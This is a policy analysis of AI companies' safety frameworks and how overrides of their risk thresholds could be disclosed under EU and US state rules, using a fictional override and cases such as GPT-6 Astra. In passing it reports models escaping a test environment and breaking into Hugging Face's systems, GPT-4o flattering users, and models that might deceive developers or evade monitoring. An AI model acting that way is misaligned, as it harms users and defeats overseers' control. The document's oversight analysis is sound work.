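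Critics of the new policy objected that it rests on trust. Outside review partly addresses this objection if the reviewers see the evidence behind the decision and can publish what they find. According to Stelling and colleagues, none of the twelve companies they assessed in 2025 had promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

### How outsiders have graded the frameworks

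Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, graded twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. One criterion was whether a company had a defined protocol for "go/no-go" decisions about whether to develop or release a model. This was the best-developed part of decision-making, and ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% on it.

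| Company | Go/no-go protocol | Someone who can challenge management | Risk governance overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 75% | 25% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 75% | 50% | 35% |
| Meta | 75% | 25% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | at least 50% | 10% or less | 12% |
| xAI | 10% | 10% or less | 16% |

The scores date from 2025, and most of the frameworks have changed since. The scores still show that companies find it easier to specify who decides than to let anyone object. Meta is the clearest example, scoring 75% for its protocol and 15% for governance as a whole. OpenAI scored highest of these five for challenging management, but got only 50%, partly because its leadership can decide without the advisory group.

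Stelling and colleagues scored whether a commitment existed, not how good it was or whether the company kept it, and they acknowledge that the grades involve judgment. A 75% for go/no-go decisions means that a reader can find out who may approve a release and on what basis, but the score doesn't measure how likely the approver is to refuse one.

Coggins and colleagues examined what OpenAI's April 2025 framework obliges anyone to do. They borrowed a method that design researchers use to describe how an object makes some actions easier and others harder. For instance, a speed bump discourages speeding, while a locked gate refuses entry. They classified each of the framework's clauses as allowing, encouraging, discouraging, requesting, demanding or refusing some action by leadership, the advisory group or the board.

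They found many requests for safety measures and no demands, and classed even the board's oversight as a request. They also compared the framework with a list of 24 categories of AI risk compiled at MIT, and concluded that OpenAI gave priority to evaluating only a small minority of them. By contrast, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents High and Critical as two clear thresholds that "map to specific operational commitments".

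The analysis is persuasive about who holds power. The clauses on the advisory group let the chief executive reject its recommendations or go ahead without them, although a reader can see this without a special method. But Coggins and colleagues sometimes support their claim that the framework demands nothing by pointing out that it is only a PDF file. By that standard, no voluntary policy could demand anything, however strict, and the method couldn't distinguish a company that gave its safety staff a veto from one that didn't.

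Their claim that OpenAI "encourages" the release of models with Medium capabilities is also exaggerated. OpenAI dropped the Medium label because it had played no part in operational decisions. Dropping it allows such releases without extra safeguards but doesn't encourage them.

The two assessments are compatible, although one gives OpenAI 75% for its release protocol and the other finds that the framework guarantees nothing. OpenAI has described its procedure well, but that procedure lets one person set the safety advice aside. The description still has some value because outsiders who read the published clause about filibusters know to ask whether leadership has ever used it. They couldn't ask that about an unnamed function at Google DeepMind.

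### Whether thresholds should bind

The usual argument for leaving companies this much discretion is that the tests aren't good enough to bind anyone. Google DeepMind notes that the science of assessing AI risk is still developing, and it may settle on particular safeguards only once a model reaches a dangerous level. Meta keeps no fixed set of evaluations, because the right tests change as models improve. A company bound by a bad test could hold back a harmless model, or release a dangerous one because it scored below the threshold.

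False alarms are a reason against binding thresholds, but missed dangers are only a reason to look beyond the test. A company that commits itself to act whenever a model is flagged can still add safeguards when one isn't, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT agent.

Weak tests can also justify more caution. If a company can't tell whether a score of 66% is safe, it could set its threshold at 60% until it has a better test. Google DeepMind's safety buffer works this way. A company that cites uncertainty only when it wants to release a flagged model ignores this reason for caution.

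If discretion is unavoidable for now, outsiders need more information than they would under a fixed rule. The threshold, the score and the decision are enough to check whether a company followed a binding threshold. To check a company's judgment, outsiders also need the evidence it weighed, its reasons and the objections of staff who disagreed.

Companies that keep discretion don't consistently promise fuller disclosure in return. Meta keeps a good deal of discretion and promises fairly full reports, but xAI keeps at least as much and promises to disclose far less. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that discretion may be a practical response to technical uncertainty, but add that it limits what outsiders can assess before harm occurs.

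Fuller disclosure also has drawbacks. Describing exactly where a filter fails would help people get past it, so a company may need to delay or redact some details. A harder problem is that companies can be punished for being open. A company that admits overriding a precise threshold provides evidence against itself, and in California it could be fined for breaking its own framework. A competitor that promised only to use good judgment would have little to admit. If critics and regulators treat every disclosed override as a scandal, companies will learn to write rules too vague to break.

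Even so, the weakness of the tests is a better argument for allowing overrides than for making thresholds non-binding. A company could treat its thresholds as binding unless a named person signs a dated, published statement overriding them. It could then still release a model that a faulty test had flagged, but it would have to disclose the override.

A company that wanted a proper override procedure could copy most of it from its competitors, but it would itself have to add the promise to publish each departure. Anthropic's 2025 policy had a named risk officer, OpenAI has a standing advisory group and a public log of rule changes, and Meta promises to publish its reasons for each release. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that adopted the best governance practice found among the twelve would score 75%, against a median of 20%.

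## What must be disclosed to the public, regulators and auditors

European and American lawmakers have started to require reports on how companies test and release their most capable models. None of their rules requires a company to announce an override when it happens, so an outsider would usually have to infer that one occurred from documents the company wrote for other purposes.

In Europe, the main text is the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that signing it is voluntary, but companies that sign can use it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, is the model for the American laws. New York followed with the RAISE Act, whose amended text is the New York State Senate's *S.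 8828*, and Illinois with SB 315.

The main duties in all three state laws fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). The Illinois law takes effect on the same day, but its framework and audit requirements do not apply until 2028, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

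| Rules | In force | Must anyone report an override as such? | Who could find out? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | 2025, for companies that sign | The company, in its own periodic assessment, which it doesn't have to send to anyone | The EU's AI Office, by comparing documents or asking for more | None in the Code; under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
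| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | No | Careful readers of the public report; the attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | No | The same, plus a new state office | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027; audits from 2028 | The auditor, if the departure is material | The auditor, then the state and the public, with redactions | $1 million, then $3 million |

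The New York and California laws may not remain in their current form. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) warns that they could conflict with an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge burdensome state rules on AI.

The sample override entry shows what each set of rules would require the company to disclose. J. Marsh, the fictional company's chief risk officer, released a model without vetting customers although the model had scored 23% on a computer-intrusion test, above the 20% threshold. He believed that published solutions had raised the score from 18%, but two testers disagreed. Suppose the company had written the 20% rule into its published framework, had signed the EU Code, and was subject to all three state laws.

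### The model report

Under the EU Code, a company must give the AI Office a full model report by the time it puts the model on the market, redacting only what national security law requires. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days late, but the company must still explain without delay why it went ahead.

The report has to include every test result that helps to explain the model's systemic risks, so the AI Office should see the 23%. The company also has to justify in detail why it considers the risks acceptable and describe how it made the decision. It doesn't have to say that it departed from its own rule or that two testers objected. To notice the departure, an official would have to compare the 23% with the 20% in the company's framework, which the AI Office also holds unredacted. The comparison should take a few minutes,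 but an official might not think to make it.

Marsh would find the Code's *safety margin* harder to get around. It requires the company to allow for three kinds of error when judging whether a risk is acceptable: the model may improve after the assessment, the testers may have failed to bring out all its abilities, and users may get past the safeguards. The European Commission sets no size for the margin. If the company had chosen three percentage points, it would have had to treat any score of 17% or more as reaching the 20% threshold, so the model would have needed vetting even at Marsh's corrected figure of 18%.

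The company must also list the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. Marsh's argument depends on the published solutions, so an obvious condition is that the model scores 20% or more on new tasks. The June rerun gave 22%, which would have met that condition and required the company to update its report. Writing the condition down in May makes it much harder to explain away the June result. But the company chooses its own conditions and could pick ones unlikely ever to be met, such as a confirmed attack by a customer.

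The public would see much less, because companies that sign the Code publish a summary of the model report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

California's SB 53 gives the public more information by requiring a large developer to publish a transparency report no later than the day it releases a new frontier model. The report summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and "other steps taken to fulfill the requirements" of its framework. That wording covers only steps the company took, so the invented company could describe its daily cap on the network tools and leave out the vetting it skipped.

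The company would have to describe the result carefully, because SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about a company's compliance with its own framework. If it reported only the corrected 18%, the attorney general would have a good argument that the report was misleading, because it would present a flagged model as one that met the rule.

SB 53 exempts a statement only if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances, so the company couldn't rely on Marsh's sincerity alone. It is less clear whether the statement was reasonable. The published solutions were a real fault in the test, but Marsh had heard the testers' objection and hadn't ordered a rerun. A record of that objection would therefore matter in court as well as inside the company.

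If the attorney general proved that the company both broke its framework and misled the public about doing so, the maximum penalty would presumably be $2 million, for two violations. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in that much in less than an hour. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, amendments reduced the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exemption.

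A company can also avoid misleading statements by saying very little. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's New AI Law, Does*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that the ban on misleading statements gives companies a reason not to talk about catastrophic risk. The required summaries limit this, because they must include the company's assessments and their results. But the company could publish the 23% result without mentioning the 20% threshold, and a reader who didn't look up the framework wouldn't know about the override.

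The definition of catastrophic risk also leaves a gap. In all three states it means a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The company's test measures what the model can do without help, so the risk it measures probably falls within the definition. If the company had a threshold for how much the model helps human hackers, it could argue that the threshold isn't part of the framework the law requires it to follow, even if the two appear in the same document.

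### The changelog

A company that changes its threshold leaves a fuller record than one that ignores it. If a large developer materially changes its framework, all three states require it to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The EU Code requires a changelog for every update, describing how and why the framework changed, with a version number and a date. The company must also send the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it.

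If the invented company had raised its threshold to 25% on 20 May, changelog readers would eventually have seen the new number and could have compared the date of the change with that of the 14 May test result. The American deadline would have allowed the company to release the model on 28 May and publish the change on 19 June. OpenAI's own 30-day promise leaves the same gap. Marsh instead left the threshold unchanged and made an exception for one model, so there was no change to publish.

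The duty to disclose also depends on what the company wrote in the framework. If the framework described the dangerous ability only in words, the company could raise the threshold score from 20% to 25% and say, with some justification, that it hadn't modified the framework.

The accounts of revisions that Zhu examined suggest that a published justification may not tell readers much. A company might satisfy the law by saying that it had "updated its cyber thresholds to reflect new evidence". SB 53 also doesn't require a company to keep its old framework online, so outsiders who want to compare versions may need to save their own copies.

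### Confidential filings

Regulators also receive documents that the public doesn't see. In California, large developers send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. In New York, a similar filing goes to the new office in the Department of Financial Services. An official might notice from these summaries that a company had broken its own rule about letting employees use a model. The summaries wouldn't include Marsh's decision, because it was about customers rather than internal use.

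Companies must also report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. These include the theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. An override doesn't count as an incident, so if a customer used the unvetted network tools to cause a disaster, the state might learn about the override only when it investigated afterward.

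New York's office could ask for more. A large developer can't operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement that contains "all the information required by the office". The items the New York State Senate lists are administrative, such as the company's addresses, owners and contacts. But the office can make rules, and it might be able to add a yearly count of overrides to the form. A company could challenge that as going beyond what the legislature intended.

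Of these texts, the EU Code comes closest to requiring an override record. A company that signs it must assess its own framework at least every 12 months once it has a model on the market, and sooner if it has reason to think it has seriously departed from the framework. The assessment must include "any instances of, and reasons for, non-adherence" since the last one. If these suggest a risk of further departures, the company must also plan how to prevent them. Marsh's decision would belong in this assessment as an instance of non-adherence.

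The chapter doesn't require the company to send the assessment to the AI Office. Companies must keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk management and provide them on request, so an official could presumably get the assessment by asking, but would need a reason to ask. The company also doesn't have to keep these decisions in one place, and it may put the file together after the request arrives, when the people writing it already know what happened after the decisions.

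### Illinois audits

From 2028, each large developer in Illinois will have to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it followed the law, which will require it to comply with its own framework. The audit also covers the company's internal controls (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Neither California nor New York requires such an audit. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

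The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier text of the bill, requires the auditor to describe and explain any material departure from the law's requirements and give its rationale. That would cover Marsh's decision if the auditor found it and considered it material. The auditor would have to write that the framework called for vetting, that the company released the model without it, and that the company gave published solutions as its reason.

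The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of the published documents. The company can insist that auditors read on its premises and take no notes. This is a reasonable way to protect secrets, but it is difficult to check 60 combinations of model and threshold from memory. Regulators are less informed than the auditor because the engrossed bill entitles them only to a redacted copy of the report.

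Neither the company nor its auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the findings. But the company still chooses and pays the auditor, and auditors who want repeat business know it could hire a different firm after an unwelcome report. Credit rating agencies faced similar pressure. A regulator could reduce this pressure by assigning auditors, or by requiring a company to explain publicly why it changed firms.

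The audit is also slow. If the company had removed the vetting in May and restored it in June, the public might not read about it until the following year. That would be too late for customers to act on it, but readers would know how much to trust the company's next pass. Marsh would also have known in May that an auditor was coming.

### Employees who report an override

SB 53 protects employees who report an override while it's still in effect, if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with authority over them or the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public or that the company has broken the law.

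The second ground helps the testers a great deal because SB 53 requires a company to comply with its own framework. A tester only has to point out that the threshold was 20%, the model scored 23%, and nobody vetted the customers, without showing that the model could cause a disaster. If the framework had allowed the company to release models whose risks its leaders found acceptable, she would have had to argue about the danger with executives who have more information than she does.

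If the company then dismissed her, she would first have to show that her report probably contributed. The company would then have to prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a tougher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway. A large developer must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company and update them every month on its investigation. Directors and officers see the reports every quarter, except reports that accuse them personally, an exception that Meta's planned protocol lacks.

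SB 53 doesn't include journalists in its list of people an employee can tell. The public will get only an anonymised annual summary from the attorney general, starting in 2027. The new protections probably don't cover a product manager who overheard the decision, although SB 53 preserves an older California law that protects employees in general who report violations.

According to Morrison Foerster, the Illinois law also includes confidential channels and whistleblower protections. The amended RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers. The EU Code lists not retaliating against people who inform the authorities as one example of a healthy risk culture, so a company that signs it makes no separate promise on the subject. Other European laws do protect whistleblowers, however.

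### How detailed a framework has to be

Almost all of these channels depend on the framework. If it doesn't contain a rule that the release clearly broke, the attorney general has nothing to enforce and the tester has no violation to cite. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, treats the level of detail in frameworks as one of the choices California still has to make in implementing SB 53. The report describes the law as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving public bodies the power to verify the companies' claims.

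California requires a company to describe how it "approaches" its thresholds and safeguards, which leaves room for very general frameworks. New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. That seems stricter, but a court or the new state office will have to decide how much stricter.

An outsider can check compliance only if the framework specifies the test, the score that triggers a response, the response, and the deadline for putting it in place. If a framework promised only "appropriate safeguards", Marsh could comply by calling his daily cap appropriate. A framework that allows exceptions should also specify who can make them.

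METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) includes a rule that an auditor could check using the test results and a list of customers. A model reaches the framework's cyberattack tier if it can solve, half the time, offensive challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Before releasing such a model, the company must verify the identity of customers who want its advanced cyber capabilities and monitor for criminal use.

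METR found it harder to write a rule for biology, so it used a presumption instead. It treats a model as having reached the tier if the model performs about as well on biology tests as Claude Opus 4 or ChatGPT agent, whose developers assigned their risk levels as a precaution. A company can still argue that its model is harmless, but it first has to produce new evidence, such as a laboratory study with human participants. METR cautions that it doesn't specify how to measure some of its tiers and that the safeguards it lists may not be sufficient.

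Putting more detail in a framework has two drawbacks. A company that writes every test into its framework will have to publish a justification whenever it fixes one, and it may put off replacing a bad test to avoid doing so. Users or competitors might also learn too much from an exact score. The redaction rules in the state laws help with the second problem. A company can write an exact score, such as 20%, in its framework and black it out in the published version if that's necessary for public safety. It must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. The attorney general would then have a fixed number to compare with the result, although the public would not see it.

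STREAM, a reporting standard that researchers proposed in 2025 for tests of chemical and biological dangers, asks that model reports state which results would count as ruling a dangerous ability in or out, if these were settled before testing. A report that did the same for the intrusion test would list "20%, fixed 3 February" beside "23%, measured 14 May", so readers wouldn't have to search the framework for the threshold. STREAM is voluntary, and readers would still have to take the February date on trust unless the company had published a hash of the threshold at the time.

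### What it takes to find a hidden override

Anyone checking for overrides needs the original evidence, because a company may hide an override. Different kinds of override show up in different records, and the most useful are the dated threshold, the raw results of every test run, and the minutes of the release decision.

| What the company did | What would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Released a flagged model | The threshold in force before the test, and the score |
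| Moved the threshold | Dated versions of the threshold, and the date of the earliest result, including results from training |
| Reported only the best run | Logs of every run |
| Ruled the model out of scope | The minutes of the ruling, and a comparison with the previous model |
| Released the model before testing finished | The dates on the test logs, and the launch date |
| Fell short on a safeguard | Tests of the safeguard, and records of which customers it applied to |

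Minutes also help anyone checking the decision tell an override from a judgment the rule allowed. If the framework had let a panel of experts set aside a faulty test, a legitimate decision would look like a breach to someone who saw only the threshold and the score.

Spot checks can miss overrides. In the earlier grid, three of the 60 combinations of model and threshold were overrides. An auditor who examined 10 at random would have a 43% chance of finding at least one override, and examining 20 would raise the chance to 71%. Since frontier developers release only a few models a year, the auditor should check all 60.

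Under current rules, the AI Office is the outside body best placed to check a release decision. It receives the framework and the test results, and it can ask for records of key decisions. It also receives at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if it asks. Five samples show what kind of test was run, but an official would need the full logs to confirm that the model completed 46 tasks and not 36.

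Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. What these evaluators can find depends on what they are allowed to see. An evaluator with access only to the model could repeat the intrusion test and get about 23%, without knowing that the company had set a threshold of 20% in February. If she could also see the test logs, she could catch a company that reported only its best run. She would need to read the minutes of the release meeting, or attend it, to learn that Marsh had overruled two testers.

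The companies could publish the terms of access so that outsiders know which of these checks the evaluators can make. Evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill may also hesitate to publish what they find. The EU Code limits how long a company can hold back findings from outside evaluators who study models after release. The limit is 30 business days, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance because publishing would materially increase the risk. Companies could apply the same limit to embedded evaluators.

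### Objections to publishing overrides

The risk of helping attackers is a good reason to delay some details until the company has fixed a weakness, but it doesn't justify keeping the override itself secret. In Marsh's case there was little to hide, since any attacker who signed up would have noticed that nobody vetted him. By 19 June the company could safely have published this:

"On 28 May we released the model to all customers, although its score on our intrusion test had reached the level that called for vetting. We believed that published solutions had inflated the score. A later test did not support this, and we introduced vetting on 19 June."

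Trade secrets are a weaker objection. A competitor might learn something from exact scores or the design of a test, but the entry above contains neither. Companies also advertise their models' scores on coding and mathematics, so they can't treat every result as a secret. They have a stronger case for withholding the names of junior staff and the wording of their objections, which outsiders rarely need.

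The hardest objection to answer is that a company admitting an override in California could be fined up to $1 million. If it hides the override, it could be fined up to $2 million for breaking its framework and misleading the public. But if the attorney general finds one in ten hidden overrides, the expected fine is at most $200,000. The company might also worry about its reputation and whistleblowers, but hiding the override would lower its expected fines. Writing a framework too vague to break would lower them further.

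An attorney general could weaken the first of these incentives without a new law. SB 53 ties the size of the penalty to the severity of the violation, so the state could announce that it will treat a promptly disclosed override as much less severe than a hidden one. If a hidden override has a one-in-ten chance of being discovered, disclosure is cheaper only if the penalty for a disclosed override stays below $200,000. If better audits found half of all hidden overrides, the expected penalty for hiding one would be $1 million, and the state could penalize disclosed overrides more heavily while still keeping disclosure cheaper.

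If penalties for disclosed overrides are lenient, companies could treat them as the price of an override, especially companies for which $200,000 is a trivial sum. The state could limit the reduced penalty to overrides that come with a written reason, a named decision-maker and an expiry date, and withdraw it if the company repeatedly overrides the same threshold. A company could also write an override procedure into its framework, so that a disclosed override that followed the procedure wouldn't be a violation.

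Only a required minimum level of detail would stop companies from writing vague rules. Lenient penalties wouldn't, because a company whose framework is too vague to break has no penalty to reduce. New York's office may be able to set a minimum through its rulemaking power, and California could set one by changing its law.

### Different disclosures for different readers

Most of the objections apply to publishing everything to everyone at once. A company could instead publish the number of overrides and a short summary of each, and give regulators and auditors the full entries.

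In its count, the company in the grid would report that it had overridden three of ten flags and had no result for six combinations. It would describe each override in a few sentences like those about Marsh's decision. A regulator would receive the full entry within days, with the exact threshold, the scores, the evidence and the dissent. If a public summary had to wait for a safeguard, the company would still add the override to the count immediately and tell the regulator when the summary would follow. It would need the regulator's agreement to extend the delay, because otherwise a company could keep calling a weakness too dangerous to describe without ever fixing it.

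Under this arrangement, the public has to trust officials with information it can't see. Officials may lack the staff to read the entries or the expertise to question them, and a regulator who works closely with a few companies may come to accept their reasons too easily. A state attorney general who reads about a reckless override can seek a penalty under SB 53, but the law doesn't create a power to stop the release. The public count therefore needs enough detail for journalists, customers and legislators to notice when a company's overrides increase and ask why.

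The count of overrides also has to be accurate, and a company that would hide an override from its model report could leave it out of the count too. Someone who has seen the test logs and the minutes should check the count and sign it. From 2028, Illinois will have auditors with access to much of this material, and it could ask them to certify the count also.

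## What documented releases show

Between 2022 and 2026, at least seven cases raised the question of whether an AI company had followed its own rules. None is a clear threshold override by the day-before test. In some, the company broke rules that involved no threshold, and in others the wording or the evidence leaves doubt about whether an override occurred.

| Case | Rule | Result | Decision | Who disclosed it, and when | Override? |
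|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | Approval by a joint safety board | Unknown | Microsoft ran the test without approval | A former OpenAI employee, in 2024 | Broke an approval rule; no known threshold |
| Anthropic's first policy, 2023–24 | Set tests at set intervals | Short of the thresholds, according to Anthropic | One set of tests late, some tasks replaced | Anthropic, October 2024 | Lapses in procedure |
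| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Promises to publish safety reports | Unknown at launch | Release without a report | Journalists, within about two weeks | Late evidence |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | None for testers' impressions | Good metrics, some uneasy testers | Release, then withdrawal | OpenAI, about a week later | No threshold |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Safeguards against misalignment | Treated as High in cybersecurity | Release | The Midas Project, within a week | Disputed |
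| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Halt development until safeguards are specified; release only with sufficient safeguards | Critical in cybersecurity | Partial pause, then release | OpenAI, before release | Not shown for the release; doubtful for the halt |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | An unpublished bar | Narrow miss | Withheld | The press, then OpenAI | No |

### Lapses without a threshold

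In late 2022, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the *New York Times* about the test in 2024. Microsoft first denied it, then confirmed it. The board was supposed to review models before users got them, so skipping it was a serious breach. The breach would be a threshold override only if a test result had triggered the review, and the public accounts include no such result.

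OpenAI reviewed the April 2025 update to GPT-4o before launch but had no relevant rule to apply. Its tests looked good and the users who tried the update liked it, but some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway, then withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In its account the following week, the company called the launch the wrong decision and admitted that it had no launch test for this behavior.

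OpenAI had not decided beforehand what to do if testers were uneasy, so it had no rule to override. But because the metrics looked better, it set aside a warning from people who had used the model, much as J. Marsh did in the invented override entry. OpenAI said afterwards that it would let such concerns block a launch even when the metrics were good. If that policy still holds, a similar launch today would violate it.

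In the October 2024 review that disclosed the replaced placeholder tasks, Anthropic also reported finishing one set of evaluations three days late. It considered the risk minimal because its models were still well short of the thresholds. A three-day delay is easy to admit, so this is little evidence of whether Anthropic would disclose an embarrassing override. It does show that someone at the company was checking the dates against the policy, which is the first step in recording an override.

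### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the company had released it without safeguards its own framework required, which would also have violated SB 53.

The missing safeguards were against *misalignment*, meaning harmful actions that a model takes without a user requesting them. OpenAI replied that it had complied with the law because the requirement applied only to models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It had concluded from substitute tests and expert judgment that this model lacked that ability.

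The text supports the Midas Project's reading. OpenAI's table of thresholds lists what the company requires of a model at High in cybersecurity, including safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". That entry doesn't mention autonomy. The phrase OpenAI relied on, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", is in the next column, which describes the risk.

OpenAI has a better argument from the purpose of the rule, which describes the risk that a model could get past the company's monitoring and other controls. That is less likely if the model can't work for long without help. OpenAI also accepts "lack of autonomous capability" as one of five ways to show that a model is safe from misalignment.

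But that last provision suggests that a model without autonomy *meets* the requirement, whereas OpenAI treated it as exempt. To meet the requirement, OpenAI would have to present evidence that the model can't act autonomously and the Safety Advisory Group would have to find it sufficient, while an exemption would only require the company to decide that the rule didn't apply. An outsider would therefore want to know how strong the autonomy tests were. If they were strong, OpenAI used the wrong procedure but reached a permitted result. Otherwise, it released a flagged model without a required safeguard.

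OpenAI could have ended the dispute by rewriting one line of the table. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still linked the two conditions, stating that the company's framework required internal safeguards "given Astra's cyber capabilities and ability to act autonomously". The ambiguity made no difference for Astra, because a model at Critical needs safeguards during development whether or not it is autonomous.

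### Gemini 2.5 Pro's missing report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model report, and called it its most capable model. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, compared the launch with three sets of promises. At the White House in July 2023, Google had agreed to publish reports on all major releases more powerful than existing models, including tests for dangerous capabilities where it was responsible to disclose them. It made similar promises under a G7 code in October 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

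Google told the reporters on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". It hadn't published one a week later, though a model card followed later that month. Google didn't answer when asked whether it had given the model to British or American government testers, though it had given earlier Gemini models to the British institute.

None of the promises, as Nolan and Kahn quote them, sets a deadline. Google could therefore argue that it kept its promises even if it reported late, although a promise to report on a release is much less useful if the report can come after the public has started using the model. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, called the delays at several companies "particularly disappointing" because the companies had made the commitments voluntarily.

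In the weeks between Gemini 2.5 Pro's launch and Google's report on it, outsiders knew that Google had run tests but not what the tests had found or what result would have stopped the launch. The delay doesn't show that the model had reached a threshold. But a late report is weaker evidence than a prompt one, even if every number in it is correct, because the company can decide how to present a borderline result after seeing how the public has used the model. If a threshold first appears in such a report, readers can't tell when the company chose it.

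Nolan and Kahn report that OpenAI published the system card for Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, weeks after the tool's initial release. When OpenAI announced its new framework that April, it promised to keep publishing its findings "with each frontier model release" and listed Deep Research among its examples of having done so.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical level

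GPT-6 Astra is the hardest case. It was the first model OpenAI placed at Critical, and the company was rewriting its framework when it made the decision. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was doing so because models were approaching or reaching levels it had imagined in a document that mostly dates to 2023.

The day-before test points to the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework. For a Critical model in cybersecurity, as in biology, OpenAI had to halt development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It also had to keep the risk sufficiently low during development, whether or not it planned a release. The framework didn't ban the release of a Critical model if leadership judged the safeguards sufficient.

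The framework did not define the standard for Critical. Its example safeguards and list of security controls are for models at High. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any model reached Critical, which would have been the natural time to define the standard. AI Lab Watch had already complained in 2025 that the sections on safeguards generally didn't specify a level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

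OpenAI's own posts make it possible to follow most of what happened next.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July breach of Hugging Face | Paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's |
| 6 August | Concluded that it couldn't rule out Critical for Astra |
| 7 August | Announced this, and paused Astra work that didn't meet new security requirements |
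| 18 August | Reported that some Astra work was running under the new controls and much was still paused |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra |
| 1 September | Announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Began the release and published the system card |

In the July breach, OpenAI models other than Astra escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

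### Whether OpenAI had to stop work on Astra

OpenAI slowed Astra's development but didn't halt it. Under the strictest reading of its framework, the company should have stopped all work on the model from 7 August until it had written a Critical standard, because it had already begun to treat Astra as possibly Critical. The framework calls for additional safeguards on models "forecasted to reach" that level as well as those that have reached it.

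OpenAI has two replies. The first is that the halt applies to a model that has reached Critical, and on 7 August the company had only failed to rule that out. The second is that the framework requires it to have specified adequate safeguards, which it can do by writing them down. On 7 August, OpenAI listed several, including isolated test environments, restricted network access, stronger protection of the model's weights, and monitoring of all uses in which Astra could take actions. It paused the Astra work that didn't yet meet them.

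Whether that list amounted to a Critical standard is debatable. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger security requirements over the preceding weeks. So it was apparently still working out at least some of the requirements while parts of Astra's development continued. On 1 September, OpenAI said that safeguards at this level must robustly prevent attackers from using the model against well-defended systems, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. By then it had restarted the large training run, though it says it put the new requirements in place first.

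OpenAI probably satisfied a loose reading of the rule but not the strict one. An internal document setting out the Critical standard and dated no later than 7 August would settle the question, if one exists. In any case, the halt applies to development, so breaching it would be a different failure from a threshold override, which concerns release.

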